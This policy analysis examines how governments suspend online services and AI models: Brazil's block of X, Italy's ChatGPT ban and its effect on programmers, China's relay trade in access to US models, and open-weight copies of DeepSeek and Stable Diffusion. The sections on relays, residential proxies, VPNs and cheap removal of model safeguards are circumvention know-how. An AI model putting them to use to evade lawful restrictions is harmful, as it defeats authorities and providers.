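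### Brazil's block of X

The dispute in Brazil began with individual accounts. On 7 August 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, ordered X to block certain users he was investigating. X did not comply, and on 16 August he repeated the order with a higher daily fine, according to Zanin (2024), an opinion by another judge on the court. Moraes also threatened to arrest X's legal representative in Brazil. The next day X announced it was closing its Brazilian office.

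Brazilian law requires a foreign company operating in the country to have a representative there who can receive court papers. X closed its office, which left the court with no one to serve. On 28 August Moraes gave the company 24 hours to name a new representative, in a summons that the court posted on X. The court's staff recorded at 8:08 pm on 29 August that X had not replied.

X's owner, Elon Musk, accused Moraes of destroying free speech for political purposes. Moraes wrote that X was closing its office so it could keep disobeying the courts.

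#### The order and its partial withdrawal

Moraes ordered the suspension on 30 August. The text, reproduced in Moraes (2024), has three parts:

- X had to stop operating in Brazil until it obeyed the court's earlier orders, paid its fines and named a representative. Anatel's president had to arrange this immediately and report back within 24 hours.
- Apple and Google had five days to remove X from their stores and stop people using it on their phones. They also had to remove VPN apps, including Proton VPN and NordVPN. Internet providers, phone companies and operators of the main long-distance networks had the same five days to block X.
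- Anyone who used a VPN or similar means to reach X faced a fine of 50,000 reais (about $8,900) a day.

Later the same day Moraes suspended the second part in full. He reasoned that X might still comply and that he should avoid needless trouble for other companies. This spared the VPN apps, but Apple and Google also no longer had to remove X. The network block went ahead because the first part already required Anatel to arrange it.

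On 2 September a panel of five judges upheld both the suspension and the fine for using a VPN. Cristiano Zanin, one of the five, relied on judges' general power to make people obey court orders, and on a Brazilian internet law that allows temporary suspensions.

#### How the block spread

X began to fail at about ten past midnight on 31 August. Some people could still use it that day, depending on their internet provider and whether their phone was on Wi-Fi, according to Global Voices' *What you need to know about the X (formerly Twitter) situation* (2024). By 1 September it was down.

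Anatel had given providers five days from 31 August, but most users lost access well before the deadline. The regulator was checking more than 20,000 companies and could suspend or revoke the licence of any that failed to comply, as reported in The Signal's *Brazil's telecom regulator warns Starlink its license could be revoked* (2024). But three operators, Vivo, Claro and TIM, carry nearly all of Brazil's mobile connections, so those three could cut off most phones.

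Brazilian providers also had experience with blocking orders. Ayub (2026) counted 304 that a single provider received between December 2022 and June 2025, about ten a month.

Independent measurements confirm the block on the larger networks. OONI, a project that tracks internet censorship, collects test results from volunteers' phones and computers. Yachmeneva's *Brazil blocked Twitter/X* reports signs of blocking on more than 25 networks from 31 August. Some networks blocked X's IP addresses and others gave false DNS answers. The tests provide little evidence about the thousands of small providers that no volunteer was using.

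#### Starlink's refusal

Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, told Anatel on 1 September that it would not block X until the court released its money. Moraes had frozen Starlink's Brazilian accounts to cover X's fines, arguing that the two companies formed a single economic group because Musk controlled both. Starlink objected that it was not a party to the case against X, but Zanin rejected its appeal, according to Fortune (2024).

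Anatel's president, Carlos Baigorri, warned that Starlink could lose its licence (MercoPress' *Starlink not banning X in Brazil* (2024)). Starlink gave in two days after refusing to block X. Moraes cites a count from earlier that year of about 150,000 Starlink subscribers in Brazil, so the company could not have kept X open for many people. But if Anatel had let one company ignore the order, other providers would have had less reason to obey it.

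The freeze worked as a way to collect the fines, but it also gave an intermediary a reason to resist. The Brazilian journalist Andréia Sadi reported that other Supreme Court judges supported blocking X but thought Moraes had gone too far against Starlink.

#### X's return for a day

On 18 September X started working again for many people in Brazil. It had changed network suppliers and was now using Cloudflare, a company whose servers sit between websites and their visitors, so internet providers that were blocking X's old addresses no longer stopped its traffic. Blocking Cloudflare's addresses would also have cut off other sites that used them.

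In a statement carried by Congresso em Foco, Anatel accused X of deliberately defying the court. X said its return was inadvertent and that it had needed new suppliers because the block disrupted the equipment it used to serve the rest of Latin America. That could explain why X changed suppliers, but X did not refuse Brazilian users at its own servers, which it could have done.

Moraes ordered X to close the new route at once or pay 5 million reais a day (Almeida, 2024). Almeida also mentions an update to X's app. X could still send updates to Brazilian phones because Moraes had withdrawn his order to the app stores, and that withdrawal may have made X's return easier.

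By 19 September Cloudflare had reportedly separated X's traffic from that of its other customers, which let internet providers block X again. Techdirt's *ExTwitter’s Brazil Ban Evasion* also reported that Cloudflare would isolate the traffic. Anatel credited the company with active support, but its chief executive, Matthew Prince, later said that it had neither helped X evade the block nor helped the regulator restore it. Whatever Cloudflare intended, providers could not easily have restored the block while X shared addresses with other sites.

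#### Fines and concessions

By 13 September the government had taken 18.35 million reais (about $3.3 million) from the bank accounts of X and Starlink, and Moraes had released Starlink's money. X stayed blocked because it had not met his other conditions. On 21 September he found that it had still not fully complied and gave it five days to send more documents. X eventually named a representative, blocked the user accounts and settled fines of about $5.2 million in all.

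Moraes lifted the suspension of X on 8 October, after 39 days. Anatel began notifying internet providers the next day and let each one decide when to restore access. According to Yachmeneva, access returned on 11 October, so restoring X took longer than blocking it.

Fines alone had not made X comply. In his order of 30 August, Moraes called the daily fines, the claim on Starlink and the summons "totally useless". X began to comply only after about three weeks offline in Brazil, when the government had already collected most of the money. It most likely did so because it wanted its Brazilian users back, more than a million of whom had joined its rival Bluesky in the first two days. The new fine of 5 million reais a day probably added to the pressure.

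### Speed and leverage

| | TikTok in India | X in Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Date of order | 29 June 2020 | 30 August 2024 |
| Provider's response | Complied within a day | Resisted for about three weeks |
| App stores | Removed TikTok by the next morning | Had no order in force to remove X |
| Time to effect | About a day | About a day, with some users still connected until 1 September |
| Gaps in the block | Some of the other apps stayed in Google's store until 2 July | Starlink's refusal; X's return on 18 September |
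| Outcome | Permanent ban in January 2021 | Return after 39 days, once X had met the court's conditions |

X's refusal did little to slow the initial block, but it made the block much harder to maintain because Anatel had to supervise thousands of companies and react when X changed suppliers. TikTok saved the Indian government most of that work by complying with its order.

Local staff gave both governments a hold over the provider at first. Brazil lost this hold when Moraes threatened arrest and X responded by withdrawing. He could still reach Starlink's money, but only because Musk owned that business in Brazil too. Many AI companies have no such sister company, so a court would have to look for customers' payments or other property within its reach.

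Market size also mattered. Losing India or Brazil hurts a global service, but a provider might accept losing a small country rather than make concessions. A small country's internet providers would still obey its regulator, because their whole business depends on their licences. The country could therefore block a service about as quickly as Brazil did, but might have to keep the block in place for much longer.

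The Internet Society, which campaigns for an open internet, warns in *Perspectives on Internet Content Blocking* (2025) that DNS and IP blocks often leave the underlying problem unsolved. Brazil is a partial exception, because its problem was a company that would not obey the court, and a block with some gaps was enough to make the company comply. If a government feared what an AI model could help people do, even a few gaps might matter, because the people the government feared most could be the ones who used them.

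### Models inside other companies' software

Both countries blocked services that people opened directly on their phones or computers. The same measures would not stop people from using an AI model through another company's software, such as a shop's chatbot that calls the model through an API.

The shop's own requests to the model are also hard to block. If the shop rents a server abroad, its requests may never cross a network in the customer's country. A block on the data centre's network could stop requests from a server inside the country, but the shop could move that server or send its requests through a server abroad.

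In its advice on AI, Anatel suggests responding to an app that generates illegal images by removing it from the stores and, where necessary, blocking its website. This can work against that app, but if the app gets its images from a model through an API, other apps can still use the model.

The intermediaries an authority would need most are app stores and the cloud companies that sell access to other companies' models.

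| Intermediary | How it could cut access | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company that resells the model | Close access for customers in the country | Customers who buy directly from the provider |
| Company that builds the model into its software | Remove the feature or switch to another model | Other software that uses the model, including foreign products |
| Company that hosts the provider's model | Stop running it | Copies running in other data centres |
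| Content delivery network | Refuse requests to the API | Connections by another route |
| Payment company | Stop payments to the provider | Prepaid use, foreign payment accounts and free access |

Cloud companies that resell models are the most useful place for a government to start. They know which businesses have accounts with them, and the largest have offices, customers and often data centres in many countries. During the US shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026, Amazon revoked access for its customers in every region, but it did so at Anthropic's request. If a government ordered Amazon to cut off a model against the provider's wishes, Amazon would have to weigh that order against its contract, and perhaps against the law of the provider's home country.

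Orders to the businesses that use the model would reach those that buy directly from the provider. A government could start with companies it already supervises, such as banks, hospitals and phone companies, which could lose their licences and have staff who can answer its questions. Smaller developers would be harder to find, and the government might need the provider's customer list to identify them. A provider that was already refusing to cooperate would have little reason to hand it over.

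## How users get around a block, and how to measure it

A person who loses access to a chatbot can look for another way to reach it or switch to a rival. Both take effort, and many people give up if it takes too much. People can get around a block only while the service still runs for someone else.

### Routes around a block

| Route | What it costs the user | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| VPN | A subscription, or some privacy if the VPN is free; often a slower connection | The provider refuses known VPN addresses or checks the account |
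| Tor | No money, but a slow connection | The provider refuses the addresses where traffic leaves Tor, which are public |
| Foreign account | A foreign phone number, payment card or subsidiary | The provider checks who is really using the account |
| Reseller | A fee, and the reseller can read every question | The provider closes the reseller's accounts |
| Rival service | Time to get used to another product | The authority blocks the rival too |

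A VPN is the simplest way around a block for most people. During Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023, "free VPN" and the browser Opera, which has a built-in VPN, were among the fastest-rising searches linked to the chatbot, according to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (Bolici, Varone and Diana, 2024). The company that runs a free VPN can see which sites its customers visit. Some Italians who supported the ban on privacy grounds worried that it would push people towards insecure VPNs.

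Governments can discourage VPN use by threatening fines, as Brazil did, and employers can forbid it. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues point out in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023) that company security rules may stop staff from using a VPN at work, especially at listed firms. Many programmers work for themselves or for small firms and face fewer such rules.

Large companies can also use a foreign subsidiary. Chinese companies including Ant Group and ByteDance have reportedly reached Anthropic's Claude models through overseas entities and cloud services (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*). Anthropic has responded by trying harder to detect such customers.

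Switching to a rival does not count as circumvention, but it may leave the harm in place.

### The relay trade in China

American AI companies do not let people in China use their leading models, and there is now a large trade in ways to get around that restriction. This trade shows how evasion can develop when sellers have time to organise it, although it does not test a suspension order, because the companies themselves keep these users out.

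The sellers run relays, which are servers that pool several accounts with an AI company. Each customer gets a key to the relay, which sends their questions to the model through one of its accounts and returns the answers. The AI company sees only the relay, so it cannot easily tell how many people are using an account or where they are.

In September 2026 the security firm Team Cymru put the number of relays serving users in China at more than 80,000 (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*). The firm had earlier confirmed 10,867 of them in eight days of scanning. The higher total may be due as much to a longer search as to a growing trade.

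Most of the first 10,867 relays ran sub2api, a program published on the developer site GitHub. It turns subscriptions into API access and bills each customer separately. Its 26 commercial sponsors include 15 companies that sell access to models through relays, two that sell accounts, and seven that sell residential proxies, which send traffic through home internet connections so it looks like household traffic.

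This access may cost some customers much less than lawful access. A column in ZDNet Korea, 안 (2026), *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, puts the price at 10 per cent of the official rate. Team Cymru found that account sellers exploit promotional offers and may also use stolen login details, which would help explain the discount.

Relay users also lose privacy, because whoever runs the relay can read their questions and the model's answers. In June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned developers that relay services could lead to privacy breaches and illicit data trading (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*).

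Cryptocurrency helps finance the trade, according to Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026), so an order to card companies might do little to stop it. Chainalysis has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells tools for tracing such payments.

China reportedly acted against domestic relay platforms for ChatGPT and Claude in August 2026, but the trade continued. In early October, six of the roughly 30 tenants of one Beijing office building were selling access to Claude and other American models, according to a single occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

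Traffic data give a better idea of scale. Team Cymru studied a group of 304 relays on rented servers in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong sent them about 14 terabytes and received more than 7 terabytes. People were clearly using the relays, but the data do not show how many, because one address might belong to a single person or a whole office. The data also cannot show whether China's action reduced the traffic without matching figures from before August.

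The location of the relays limits what China can do on its own. It can close a seller's office in Beijing, but it has no direct power over a server in the United States. Closing one hosting company's relays would not achieve much either, because the first 10,867 relays were spread over 457 networks and no hosting provider had more than about 11 per cent of them.

AI companies are especially worried about distillation, in which customers use a model's answers to train a cheaper competitor. American security agencies warned in September that Chinese AI firms were doing this on a large scale. Seventeen relays in Team Cymru's study sent data straight to Anthropic's API, uploading about 58 times as much as they downloaded. Team Cymru could not read the traffic and did not claim that it was distillation. Programmers submitting large amounts of code would explain the imbalance at least as well as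 distillation would, because a company copying a model mainly wants to download its answers.

### VPN figures, searches and sign-ups

Soon after ChatGPT went offline in Italy, AtlasVPN announced a 400 per cent increase in VPN traffic from the country, and TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban* repeated the figure. The report gives no starting figure, so this fivefold rise could be from 1,000 users to 5,000 or from a million to five million. AtlasVPN also sold VPNs and had an interest in making them look popular. Even an accurate count of VPN traffic would not show how much of it went to ChatGPT.

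Search data come from a neutral source, but they measure interest in VPNs, not use of them. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used searches in other EU countries to estimate how often Italians would have searched for VPNs without the ban. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, actual searches were 52.2 points above that estimate. The gap averaged 20.6 points over the week. These are points on Google's relative scale, not percentages of all Italian searches.

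The increase faded over the next three days. People may have lost interest, or they may have found a VPN that worked and had no need to search again.

The same paper also looked at daily user numbers for Tor. Ordinary Tor use in Italy barely changed, but the number of people connecting through bridges, which are unlisted entry points to the Tor network, rose by about 9.4 per cent. The paper suggests that Italians chose bridges to avoid being refused by ChatGPT, but this explanation is doubtful. A bridge hides the start of the connection from the user's internet provider, but it doesn't change the point where the traffic leaves Tor, which is the only part of the connection visible to ChatGPT. Italian internet providers were not blocking ChatGPT, so a bridge would have given users little advantage.

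Bolici and colleagues looked for direct evidence on X. They collected about 15,000 Italian posts related to the ban and read a random sample of 750. In 14 posts, users said they were using a VPN. Another 17 explained how to get round the ban, and 11 advertised other chatbots. These posts show that some people evaded the ban. But people who post about ChatGPT are probably keener on it than most of its users, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common evasion was in Italy as a whole.

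Kikuchi (2024), in *Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models*, used internet censorship data from 27 March to 11 April 2023 and concluded that the ban had left Italian users unable to access ChatGPT. This is weak evidence on evasion because the data cover less than half of the ban, and because OpenAI was blocking users at its own servers, which censorship measurements of Italian networks might not detect.

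Sign-ups to a rival service show real behaviour, but they measure switching rather than getting around the block. When Brazil blocked X, the number of new Bluesky accounts jumped, according to *A Blue Start* (2025), a study of Bluesky's records. *Bootstrapping Social Networks* (2025) counted daily posts, likes and new follows on Bluesky and found a surge in activity from Brazil, so the newcomers were using their accounts. Some of them may also have kept using X through a VPN, which Bluesky's records cannot show. A survey might not reveal it either, since people risked a heavy fine and had reason to hide it.

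When Nigeria's government banned Twitter (now X) from June 2021 to January 2022, many Nigerians signed up to Koo, an Indian rival, but most soon stopped using it. *How Language, Culture, and Geography shape Online Dialogue* (2024) attributes this partly to popular resistance to the ban. Users soon found ways around the ban, and VPNs became more common across the country. The paper's figures on Koo use data from Koo, but it relies on other people's reports for the spread of VPNs.

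The provider is in the best position to measure evasion. OpenAI could have counted the accounts that were regularly active in Italy before the ban and checked how many stayed active from foreign IP addresses. It would have had to allow for travellers, perhaps by making the same count for France. The result would be a minimum, because it would miss people who opened new foreign accounts or went through a reseller. If the provider is cooperating, an authority could require such a count in its order.

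### What happened to Italian programmers

Several researchers measured how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected people's work, which gives indirect evidence about whether users got around it. If everyone who relied on ChatGPT had quickly found a way to reach it, their output should hardly have changed.

Three of these papers use data from GitHub, where programmers store and share code. The site records the time of each edit. Kreitmeir and Raschky published the first paper in April 2023, while the ban was still in force. In June 2024 they replaced it with a larger version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole ban and the weeks before and after it. All three compare changes in Italy with those in nearby countries over the same period.

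| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | First two working days of the ban, then the next three | Four working days before the ban and four during it | Eight weeks before the ban, all four weeks of it and four weeks after |
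| Main measure | Whether someone released software that day | Whether someone did any productive work that day | Weekly number of new projects, code changes and proposals for changes |
| Overall result | Fall of about 50 per cent for two days, in one group only | No significant change in output | Fall of 6.4 per cent during the ban |

The 50 per cent figure from 2023 refers only to software releases, which are rare, by people who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Their chance of releasing something on a given day fell from about 2.4 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. Their other output did not fall significantly, and people who listed no organisation showed no effect. Releases recovered after two working days, which the study attributes to people finding ways round the ban.

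The 2024 version reports instead that less experienced programmers, meaning those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, were about 10 per cent more likely to do some productive work in the first two working days of the ban. Project owners also accepted a larger share of the changes these programmers proposed. The paper suggests that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that took a long time to correct.

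Experienced programmers produced about as much as before but did worse at more routine work, such as resolving reported problems. This loss is less certain than the beginners' gain in quality. After correction for the number of outcomes tested, it narrowly misses even a lenient threshold for statistical significance, but it also appears in comparisons of people working on the same project.

Bonabi and colleagues found almost the opposite for beginners. In the quarter of their sample that had joined GitHub most recently, output fell by 15.2 per cent during the ban and had not fully recovered four weeks after it ended. More experienced programmers showed no significant change. Across the whole sample, people also took up fewer new programming languages, though the evidence is weaker. Bonabi and colleagues present the 6.4 per cent fall as a gain of the same size from access to ChatGPT.

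#### Why the results differ

Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too short to judge software development, which goes through repeated cycles of design, coding and testing. That may explain part of the difference, but it cannot explain all of it, because they found that output in Italy was already 7.9 per cent lower in the first week of the ban, which includes the four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied.

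The papers also measured output differently. The 2024 paper mainly measured whether someone worked at all on a given day, so a programmer who made two changes counted the same as one who made 20. The 2025 study counted every change. This too is only a partial explanation, because Kreitmeir and Raschky got broadly similar results when they used counts.

"Less experienced" also means different things in the two papers. In the 2024 paper it covered about half of the sample, including people who had been on GitHub for six years, while in the 2025 paper it covered only the newest quarter. Beginners who could barely code without help may have lost output, while people with a few years' experience may have done better without ChatGPT's mistakes. Nobody has tested this by applying one definition to both sets of data, and the different comparison countries may also matter.

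The 2025 study is the better guide to the ban as a whole because it has a larger sample and covers a longer period. The 2023 figure of 50 per cent is the weakest of the three results, and its authors have replaced the paper it came from.

#### What the studies suggest about evasion

The fall in beginners' output suggests that the ban stopped many of them from using ChatGPT. It can't be used to work out how many, because people who spent an hour getting around the ban would have produced less, as would people who gave up.

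Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule out VPN use as a source of error by repeating their analysis for the first week alone, when they thought few people would have had a VPN. The results were similar. But search interest in VPNs was highest on the first working day, so many people may already have been evading the ban that week. If they were, the true effect of losing ChatGPT was larger than the study found.

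The weekly figures do not suggest that evasion spread steadily either. Output was close to normal in the second and third weeks, which could mean that more people had found a way in, but in the fourth week it was 7.4 per cent lower again.

The two teams also disagree about which rival chatbots Italians could use during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote in 2024 that Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude were still available. Bonabi and colleagues give European launch dates of July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude, both after the ban, and Bertomeu and colleagues also date Bard's launch to July. But Bonabi and colleagues overstate this when they say that nobody could have switched to another general-purpose AI model, since Bolici and colleagues found Italians searching for a substitute called PizzaGPT during the ban.

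GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, also stayed available. If many people had switched to it, their output should have fallen less in the programming languages it supported. Output fell by 5.2 per cent in those languages and by 8.5 per cent in the others, a difference that Bonabi and colleagues do not consider meaningful.

Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares in Italian companies whose work was more exposed to ChatGPT did about 9 per cent worse during the ban than shares in less exposed ones. The gap was largest for small and young companies. This finding is poor evidence about who had access, because investors may have been reacting to the prospect of stricter AI rules in Italy. The shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which fits that explanation.

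Their comparison of financial analysts is more useful. During the ban, analysts in Italy published fewer forecasts than analysts abroad who covered the same Italian companies. Since the companies were the same, the gap more likely comes from the analysts' working conditions. The gap also fits the idea that office workers found the ban harder to evade than programmers did.

### When a few evaders matter

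An average evasion rate can hide how often the people an authority is most worried about get around a block. In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot has a million users in a country, of whom 99 per cent are ordinary and 1 per cent are dangerous. After a block, 8 per cent of the ordinary users get around it, compared with 60 per cent of the dangerous users, who have more skill and a stronger motive.

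| Group | Users before the block | Users after the block | Share still using the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 990,000 | 79,200 | 8 per cent |
| Dangerous | 10,000 | 6,000 | 60 per cent |
| All | 1,000,000 | 85,200 | About 8.5 per cent |

If everyone uses the chatbot equally, the block has ended about 91.5 per cent of use. But it has stopped only 40 per cent of the dangerous users, who now make up about 7 per cent of the remaining users, up from 1 per cent.

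How much harm remains depends on how much each user causes:

share of harm that remains = harm by users who evade the block ÷ harm by all users before it

If every user causes the same harm, 8.5 per cent of it remains. If each dangerous user causes 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, about 55 per cent remains.

An authority should therefore choose how to measure a block's effect according to the harm it wants to prevent. If it objects to a company collecting data from everyone who uses a chatbot, as the Garante did, total use is a reasonable measure. If it wants to protect children, it needs to know how many children still have access. If a model can help people break into computer networks, it needs to know how many capable attackers can still reach the model, which a survey is unlikely to show.

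Choosing the wrong measure could also make a policy look better than it is. Suppose the government in the example introduces a fine for using a VPN, which cuts evasion among ordinary users from 8 to 2 per cent but doesn't deter the dangerous users. The share of all users who still have access falls from 8.5 to about 2.6 per cent, but that still includes the same 6,000 dangerous users.

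## Models that have already been copied

Anyone who has downloaded the weights of an open-weight model can run it without contacting the provider, so a provider ordered to suspend the model cannot switch off those copies. People who want to keep using it do not need a VPN or a foreign account. Copies may be on a hobbyist's computer, a company's servers or other download sites, and cloud companies may rent out access to the model.

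The Chinese company DeepSeek runs a chatbot on its own servers, as OpenAI does, and also publishes the weights of its models. Italy and South Korea acted against the chatbot in early 2025.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

The Garante wrote to the two companies behind DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, eight days after the release of their R1 model, to ask how the chatbot used personal data. The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, did not plan to, and were not subject to the GDPR. They had also removed the app from Italian app stores.

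The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, found that DeepSeek's website still worked in Italy and that registered users could log in. On 30 January it ordered both DeepSeek companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy under the GDPR, which covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. The order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), lists several breaches: DeepSeek stored data in China without the required safeguards, published its privacy policy only in English and had no representative in the EU. The Garante called the limit on processing "definitive" and set no conditions for lifting it, but kept the right to decide otherwise after its investigation.

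The order made little immediate difference to users. The app was already unavailable in app stores, but installed copies still worked and the website stayed open, according to CADE's *Italy blocks DeepSeek chatbot over privacy concerns*. The Garante had threatened fines and criminal penalties, but both companies were in China. The Garante had not addressed the order to Italian internet providers, which could have blocked the website.

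DeepSeek was more cooperative with Italy's competition authority, AGCM, which also enforces consumer law. In June 2025 AGCM began investigating whether DeepSeek had failed to warn users that its chatbot could give false information. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026) reports that AGCM closed the case in January 2026 after the company made binding commitments. These included permanent warnings in Italian below the chat window, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026). The chatbot was probably still available in Italy a year after the Garante's order, since DeepSeek would hardly have needed such warnings otherwise. DeepSeek also lost much less by adding a warning than it would have by giving up its Italian users.

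In South Korea, DeepSeek worked with the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. The app disappeared from the Korean versions of Apple's and Google's stores on the evening of 15 February 2025 (Associated Press, *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns*, 2025). In April the commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' information and questions to companies in China and the United States without consent (Reuters, *South Korea says DeepSeek transferred user data, prompts without consent*, 2025).

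Downloads resumed on 28 April, after 72 days. DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy and published it in Korean, but had accepted only some of the commission's recommendations, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

| | Italy | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's response | Said EU privacy law did not apply to it | Cooperated |
| New app downloads | Stopped by DeepSeek before the order | Stopped from 15 February to 28 April 2025 |
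| Installed apps | Still worked | Still worked |
| Website | Stayed open | Stayed open |
| Published weights | Not covered | Not covered |

The Korean suspension was meant only to stop new downloads. The Express Tribune's *South Korea halts new downloads of DeepSeek over privacy concerns* (2025) reported that it did not affect people who already had the app, and ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025) reported that the website was still accessible. The commission advised existing users not to enter personal information.

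Even if DeepSeek had closed its chatbot in both countries, people could still have used R1. Microsoft began offering the model on its Azure cloud on 29 January 2025, and Amazon followed on 30 January, the day of the Italian order. The law blog datenschutz notizen notes in its summary of the Italian case that anyone may use and modify the model.

These copies did not necessarily undermine the Garante's aims. One of its main concerns was that DeepSeek stored Italians' data in China, and a business that runs R1 on its own servers does not have to send any data there. If the Garante had been worried about people using the model to cause harm, every copy would have posed the same danger as the original.

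### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Deleting a model from the site where its developer published it does not remove it from circulation. In late August 2024, the AI company Runway deleted its pages on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, including the one that held Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator. Runway gave no public reason. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory had recommended that sites stop distributing models that were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and lacked safety measures, because they had found child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, the dataset used to train the model.

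Other users soon put the model back on Hugging Face, under an account named after the model. They labeled the new page a mirror of Runway's deleted one, unaffiliated with the company. Software that fetched the model from Runway's page needed a new address, but copies already on people's computers were unaffected.

This was a company's own decision, not a government order, and Hugging Face allowed the new copy. A host that wanted to remove a model could automatically find exact copies and block new uploads of them, because every exact copy of a file has the same digital fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents. But even a slight change to the weights produces a different fingerprint, and people routinely change the weights when they compress a model or train it further.

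Modified models can also end up in products whose makers do not disclose them. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). An authority that ordered companies to stop using Moonshot's model might not have known that Cursor was affected.

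### How far businesses depend on Chinese models

Nobody knows how many businesses use Chinese open-weight models, partly because businesses can download the models without paying the developer. A December 2025 brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, concluded that Chinese models seemed to have caught up with or even overtaken foreign rivals in ability and adoption.

The most detailed evidence on American companies comes from an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results on 20 November 2026. IANS gives these details of two companies' use:

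- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. They help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

Both companies told the committees that they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. They chose the models mostly for practical reasons. DoorDash's technology chief, Andy Fang, said in July that a Moonshot model was better and cheaper, according to Fortune (2026). Companies can use Chinese models heavily without depending on them. Airbnb, for example, says it relies overwhelmingly on American models (Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*).

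The chairmen warn that if Chinese models become established, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They base this on the cases of Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the companies’ equipment in American networks, years after a House committee first warned about it.

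The companies' evidence suggests a shorter time. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model that was part of a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. In the foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee's report (2026), the chairmen write that replacing models derived from Chinese ones "can take months of work".

Removing the models from the economy could still take years, because each company would first have to find out which models it was using. The chairmen argue that tracing a model through other products is far harder than finding a piece of equipment. Companies that use a model without knowing it therefore couldn't realistically comply with an order that took effect immediately, like the Italian and American orders to providers.

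### What a government can still do

#### Pressure on hosts and limits on computing

A government can press download sites and cloud companies to stop offering a model. This would affect most users of the largest models, because few people can run one at home. The full version of R1 consists of 671 billion numbers, which take up about 671 gigabytes even at one byte each. That is more than 20 times the memory of a laptop with 32 gigabytes. People without suitable servers have to use a host, and if the large cloud companies dropped the model, many would probably switch to another one.

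However, a host in another country could keep offering the model, and a company with its own servers could run it without a host. DeepSeek also released smaller, less capable versions of R1, some of which run on an ordinary laptop.

A government could also make data centres check who rents large amounts of computing power and what for. This could limit how many copies of a model someone runs at once, which matters if the danger comes from thousands of AI agents working together. It would do much less to stop a small group from removing a model's safeguards. The House chairmen put the computing cost of removing them from the Chinese company Zhipu's latest model at a few thousand dollars, too little to stand out among a data centre's ordinary customers.

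Such limits cannot reach foreign governments that have their own data centres. According to IANS, the committees found a Chinese military project that would run models by four of the country's developers on a network with no internet connection.

#### Procurement bans

A government has most control over what its own agencies use. The US Department of Homeland Security issued an order against DeepSeek in July 2026 but disclosed it only in October (Nagle, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, 2026). The order, issued under a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains, required civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products immediately and remove those they already had, though they can ask for exceptions. It does not cover the agencies' national security systems (Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI*, 2026).

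The order extends to other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models, so agencies have to know which models are in the software they buy. The House chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models in a product and where they came from. They also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive tasks in critical infrastructure.

Such bans can keep a model out of places where a failure or a leak would do the most harm. They also give suppliers who want government customers a reason to avoid the model. The DeepSeek order does not bind private businesses or individuals, according to Yonhap's *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

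#### Warnings and defences

Warnings help when the danger is to users. Someone who learns that a chatbot sends data abroad can stop entering personal details, as the Korean commission advised, and a business can move the model to its own servers. But a warning does not stop a person who wants to use the model to harm others.

The most useful measures against such a person are those that protect the likely victims, because they work no matter who has a copy. For a model that can find security flaws, this means repairing the flaws before attackers use them. Such repairs are already needed. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. Public reports cited by the House chairmen say that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

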